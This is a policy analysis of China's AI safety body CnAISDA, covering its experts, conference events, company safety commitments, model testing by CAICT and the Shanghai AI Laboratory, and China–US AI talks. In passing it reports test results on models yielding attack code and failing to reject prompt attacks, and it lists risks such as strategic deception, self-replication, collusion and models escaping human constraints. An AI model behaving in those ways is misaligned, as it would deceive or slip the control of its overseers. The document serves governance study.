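Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and leads the Qi Zhi Institute. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. At that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said people would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk. In July 2026 he named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking as three major risks of frontier AI.

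Xue Lan has the closest links to domestic policy. He is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. Xue and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI systems. Xue also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good.

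Fu Ying, who brings diplomatic experience, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In her article on CnAISDA, she called on the leading AI powers to cooperate against catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open models, of which China is a major producer, against a warning from the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio that releasing very capable ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that such models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Although she became CnAISDA's main public voice, Singer and colleagues did not find her name on its website, so her role seems to rest on her reputation rather than on a post in the organisation.

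Zeng Yi is the exception to Tsinghua's dominance. He has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction from AI, served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has also continued to build channels outside CnAISDA, so its experts' foreign contacts evidently do not all go through it. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the inauguration of a separate International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, according to the joint statement by AIR Net (2025).

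The careers of Yao, Xue and Zeng suggest that CnAISDA is more than a front. All three had warned about extreme risks before it existed, and Yao had done so to a Chinese audience as well as abroad. If the government had only wanted a harmless name to use in diplomacy, it could have chosen less outspoken people.

The careers do not make CnAISDA independent either. Chinese law puts state universities under the leadership of their Party committees, and Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials. As a result, research priorities tend to follow national goals. Professors are also among the main channels through which new policy ideas reach the leadership, so senior academics are normally in close contact with officials. Scholars can still disagree with a regulator, as they did over the 2023 generative AI rules, but they do so as advisers within the system.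 Yao and Zeng warn of extinction in terms that go well beyond official wording, but their central demand, that humans keep control of AI, is also government policy.

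## What CnAISDA does, and what other bodies do instead

Since its launch in Paris, CnAISDA's public activity has consisted mainly of two events, both at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). The first was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was CnAISDA's first major public activity since the launch and WAIC's first main forum or plenary devoted to AI safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about losing control of AI, and the heads of CAICT and CCID.

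A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had called the conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, based on whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were modest. Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, but the official summary of his speech added little to what he had said the year before. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed shared platforms for safety testing and a global framework for exchanging information on threats. An AI safety institute could do such work, but Concordia AI found no publicly identified government body responsible for carrying out the plan.

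The second event, the Shanghai workshop of 18 July 2026, was a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure that CnAISDA held mainly with Tsinghua units. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reports that more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and other countries. Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models. Other speakers covered national AI capability and a "maturity model" for grading AI safety capability. Participants then discussed mutual recognition of standards and what role AI safety research institutions should have.

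The institute's account lists no Chinese official among the speakers, whereas officials addressed the 2025 plenary. It gives the visitors' countries but does not specify whether any of them came from a foreign safety institute. The dialogue appears to be CnAISDA's latest public event as of early December 2026, and there is no sign of a joint test, report or agreement with a foreign institute.

### The company safety commitments

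The most concrete product of the 2025 plenary was a revised set of safety commitments by Chinese companies. The AI Industry Alliance, which is tied to CAICT, released the original in December 2024, two months before CnAISDA's launch. Seventeen companies signed it, by AI Frontiers' count. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, make their models more transparent, and advance research on frontier AI safety. The text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

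The version released at CnAISDA's plenary left the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and better assessing misuse in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents or robots and does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international dialogue and share experience of managing risks.

Concordia AI counts five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17, but AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, which had signed in 2024, was absent from the second round. The two accounts could both be right if the new website kept the names of the original signatories whether or not they had accepted the revised text. Neither account explains the absence of DeepSeek, which was by then China's best-known AI developer and whose chief executive had met both Xi and Premier Li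 earlier that year.

CAICT does most of the follow-up. It began collecting examples of company practice in March 2025 and, with the alliance, launched a website summarising 43 of them. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and uninformative about what individual companies do. As of AI Frontiers' article, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the similar Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

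### Who tests the models

CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Its first edition included tests for a model's hostility to humanity and desire for power, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. An update in early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact.

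CAICT's most detailed published tests are of coding models. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the results. When the task was to write code from a description, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm unchanged. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, inputs designed to get around their safeguards. They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

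These tests resemble the British and American institutes' work on cyberattacks. CAICT anonymised most of its reported results, which makes the tests less useful to the public. Companies also choose whether to take part in the regular evaluations. For 2026, CAICT invited them to register for tests in June and July and would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The five categories cover the security of models, development platforms, applications such as smartphones, AI tools for security work, and infrastructure.

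CAICT rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" in a November 2025 report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It judged loss of control very severe but unlikely to happen soon, though it recommended long-term monitoring. The 58-page report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned of such misuse at CnAISDA's plenary four months earlier. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

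The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's work is closer to the foreign institutes' concerns. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. Under the framework, a developer identifies severe risks, sets thresholds for them, tests its model against those thresholds and decides on safeguards. The thresholds are either early warning indicators or red lines that a model should not cross. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. For an accompanying report, the two organisations tested 18 Chinese and foreign models.

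This framework puts into practice the thresholds and red lines that CnAISDA had called for in Paris. The laboratory is a member of CnAISDA, and its director, Zhou Bowen, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, but it published the framework with Concordia AI, which is not a member. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, a technical link with a foreign institute that did not require CnAISDA.

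Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended WAIC 2026, thinks foreign observers may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical testing tools, while Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how the tests should fit into governance. His account appears in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

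That account of who does the work is fair, but none of these bodies is known to have the power to make a company submit to testing. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors. The CAC has power over companies, but its compulsory checks concentrate on political content. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

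### WAICO and the talks with the United States

China's largest recent project in AI diplomacy is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li proposed it at WAIC 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders.

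Xi presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the Global South, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. A month later, Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, noted that little was known about how WAICO would work. Alvin Wang Graylin, the other lead contributor to the Asia Society collection, expects it to concentrate on infrastructure and training. If so, WAICO would compete with CnAISDA more for official attention than for tasks, since it offers no obvious way to discuss testing with the British or American institutes. Published accounts of WAICO's founding describe no role for CnAISDA.

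The talks with Washington are a more serious test of CnAISDA's standing, because they cover the subjects an AI safety institute works on. The two governments had met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that agreement, but trade negotiators held the first session. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the session took place in the United States, during the eighth round of economic and trade talks.

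Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The quoted passages are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither passage mentions CnAISDA.

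In early November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would use their next dialogue, in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CnAISDA's members have testing methods to share, so the dialogue would have been a natural place to use CnAISDA. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

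Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

CnAISDA's experts may still have influenced the two governments. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recommended stronger communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. The governments agreed on an incident channel three months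 later, and Bessent spoke of sharing test methods in November. Officials on either side could have reached the same ideas independently. Even if the centre did persuade them, its talks began more than five years before CnAISDA existed.

### The dispute over policy influence

The case that CnAISDA has influenced domestic policy rests largely on the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris launch. At the session, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found this much more specific than earlier official language and thought it resembled CnAISDA's request for "early warning thresholds". The contributor concluded that the Party's top leaders were hearing the ideas of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Xue had lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019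 on emergency management. Singer and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that the speech suggests the group "may be influencing" the leadership.

The ChinaTalk article also contains good reasons for doubt. Party staff choose the lecturer for a study session, then work with them for months to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. One earlier lecturer needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be as many as three rehearsals. At that pace, work on the April session would have begun around January, before CnAISDA's launch. Such sessions also usually set out views the leader already holds.

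The Politburo's concern about risk may also have come from Zheng Nanning, who gave its April lecture. His university, Xi'an Jiaotong, is not a member of CnAISDA. At WAIC 2025 he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260 had already called for emergency response in its first Framework, in September 2024.

A second apparent echo is even weaker. When Xi described AI as a potential "international public good" in April, he was speaking of spreading AI technology to other countries. Xue's paper used a similar phrase, "global public good", for AI safety, and was about the worldwide benefit of reducing risk.

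Official warnings have since become stronger. At WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi repeated his April 2025 call and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

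The wording of the speech points to TC260 more than to CnAISDA. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks (*neisheng* and *yansheng*). These are the Chinese terms behind the "inherent" and "derivative" risks in version 2.0 of TC260's Framework, but CnAISDA's six proposals do not use this classification.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further than Xi had. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, could threaten human survival. Yao and Zeng had been saying similar things for years. But the themes of self-improving AI and human survival could also have come from version 3.0 of the Framework, an official document that had warned of both two months earlier.

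There is better evidence for the influence of Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's experts, than for that of CnAISDA itself. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They proposed cross-border early warning and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment, and described risks that could threaten "human survival and development". The same phrase appears in version 3.0 of the Framework, which TC260 drafted under the CAC's guidance and released ten months later. The phrase may be common official language, but if it came from Zeng's report, it reached the drafters through the CAC's conference.

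Other advisers have asked for more than CnAISDA has. In 2025, the legal scholar Zhou Hui proposed giving the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems.

The leadership's priorities are a further reason for caution. The official headline of the April session, translated in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, called for self-reliance, practical applications and "orderly development". Singer and colleagues, like AI Frontiers, judge that frontier safety comes second to economic growth. Graylin heard in Shanghai in 2026 that regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. The stronger language can also be explained without any adviser's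 influence. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes for DigiChina that Chinese models are approaching the frontier and that a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to address other countries' fears.

On this evidence, individual members and experts probably have some influence, and CnAISDA has not been shown to add to it. For the 2023 generative AI rules, anyone can compare the CAC's first draft with the scholars' published proposals and the final text. Nothing similar exists for CnAISDA. Testimony from the drafters, or a dated CnAISDA submission whose wording later appeared in a regulation, would be strong evidence of its influence. So would a binding rule with the thresholds or red lines it requested in Paris, particularly if officials credited CnAISDA or gave it the job of setting them. Drafts from the CAC or the Politburo's staff that already had the early warning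 language before February 2025 would be strong evidence against its influence.

Even good records might not fully separate CnAISDA's influence from that of its experts. Xue Lan, for example, holds several posts, and an official who takes his advice has little reason to note which role he gave it in.
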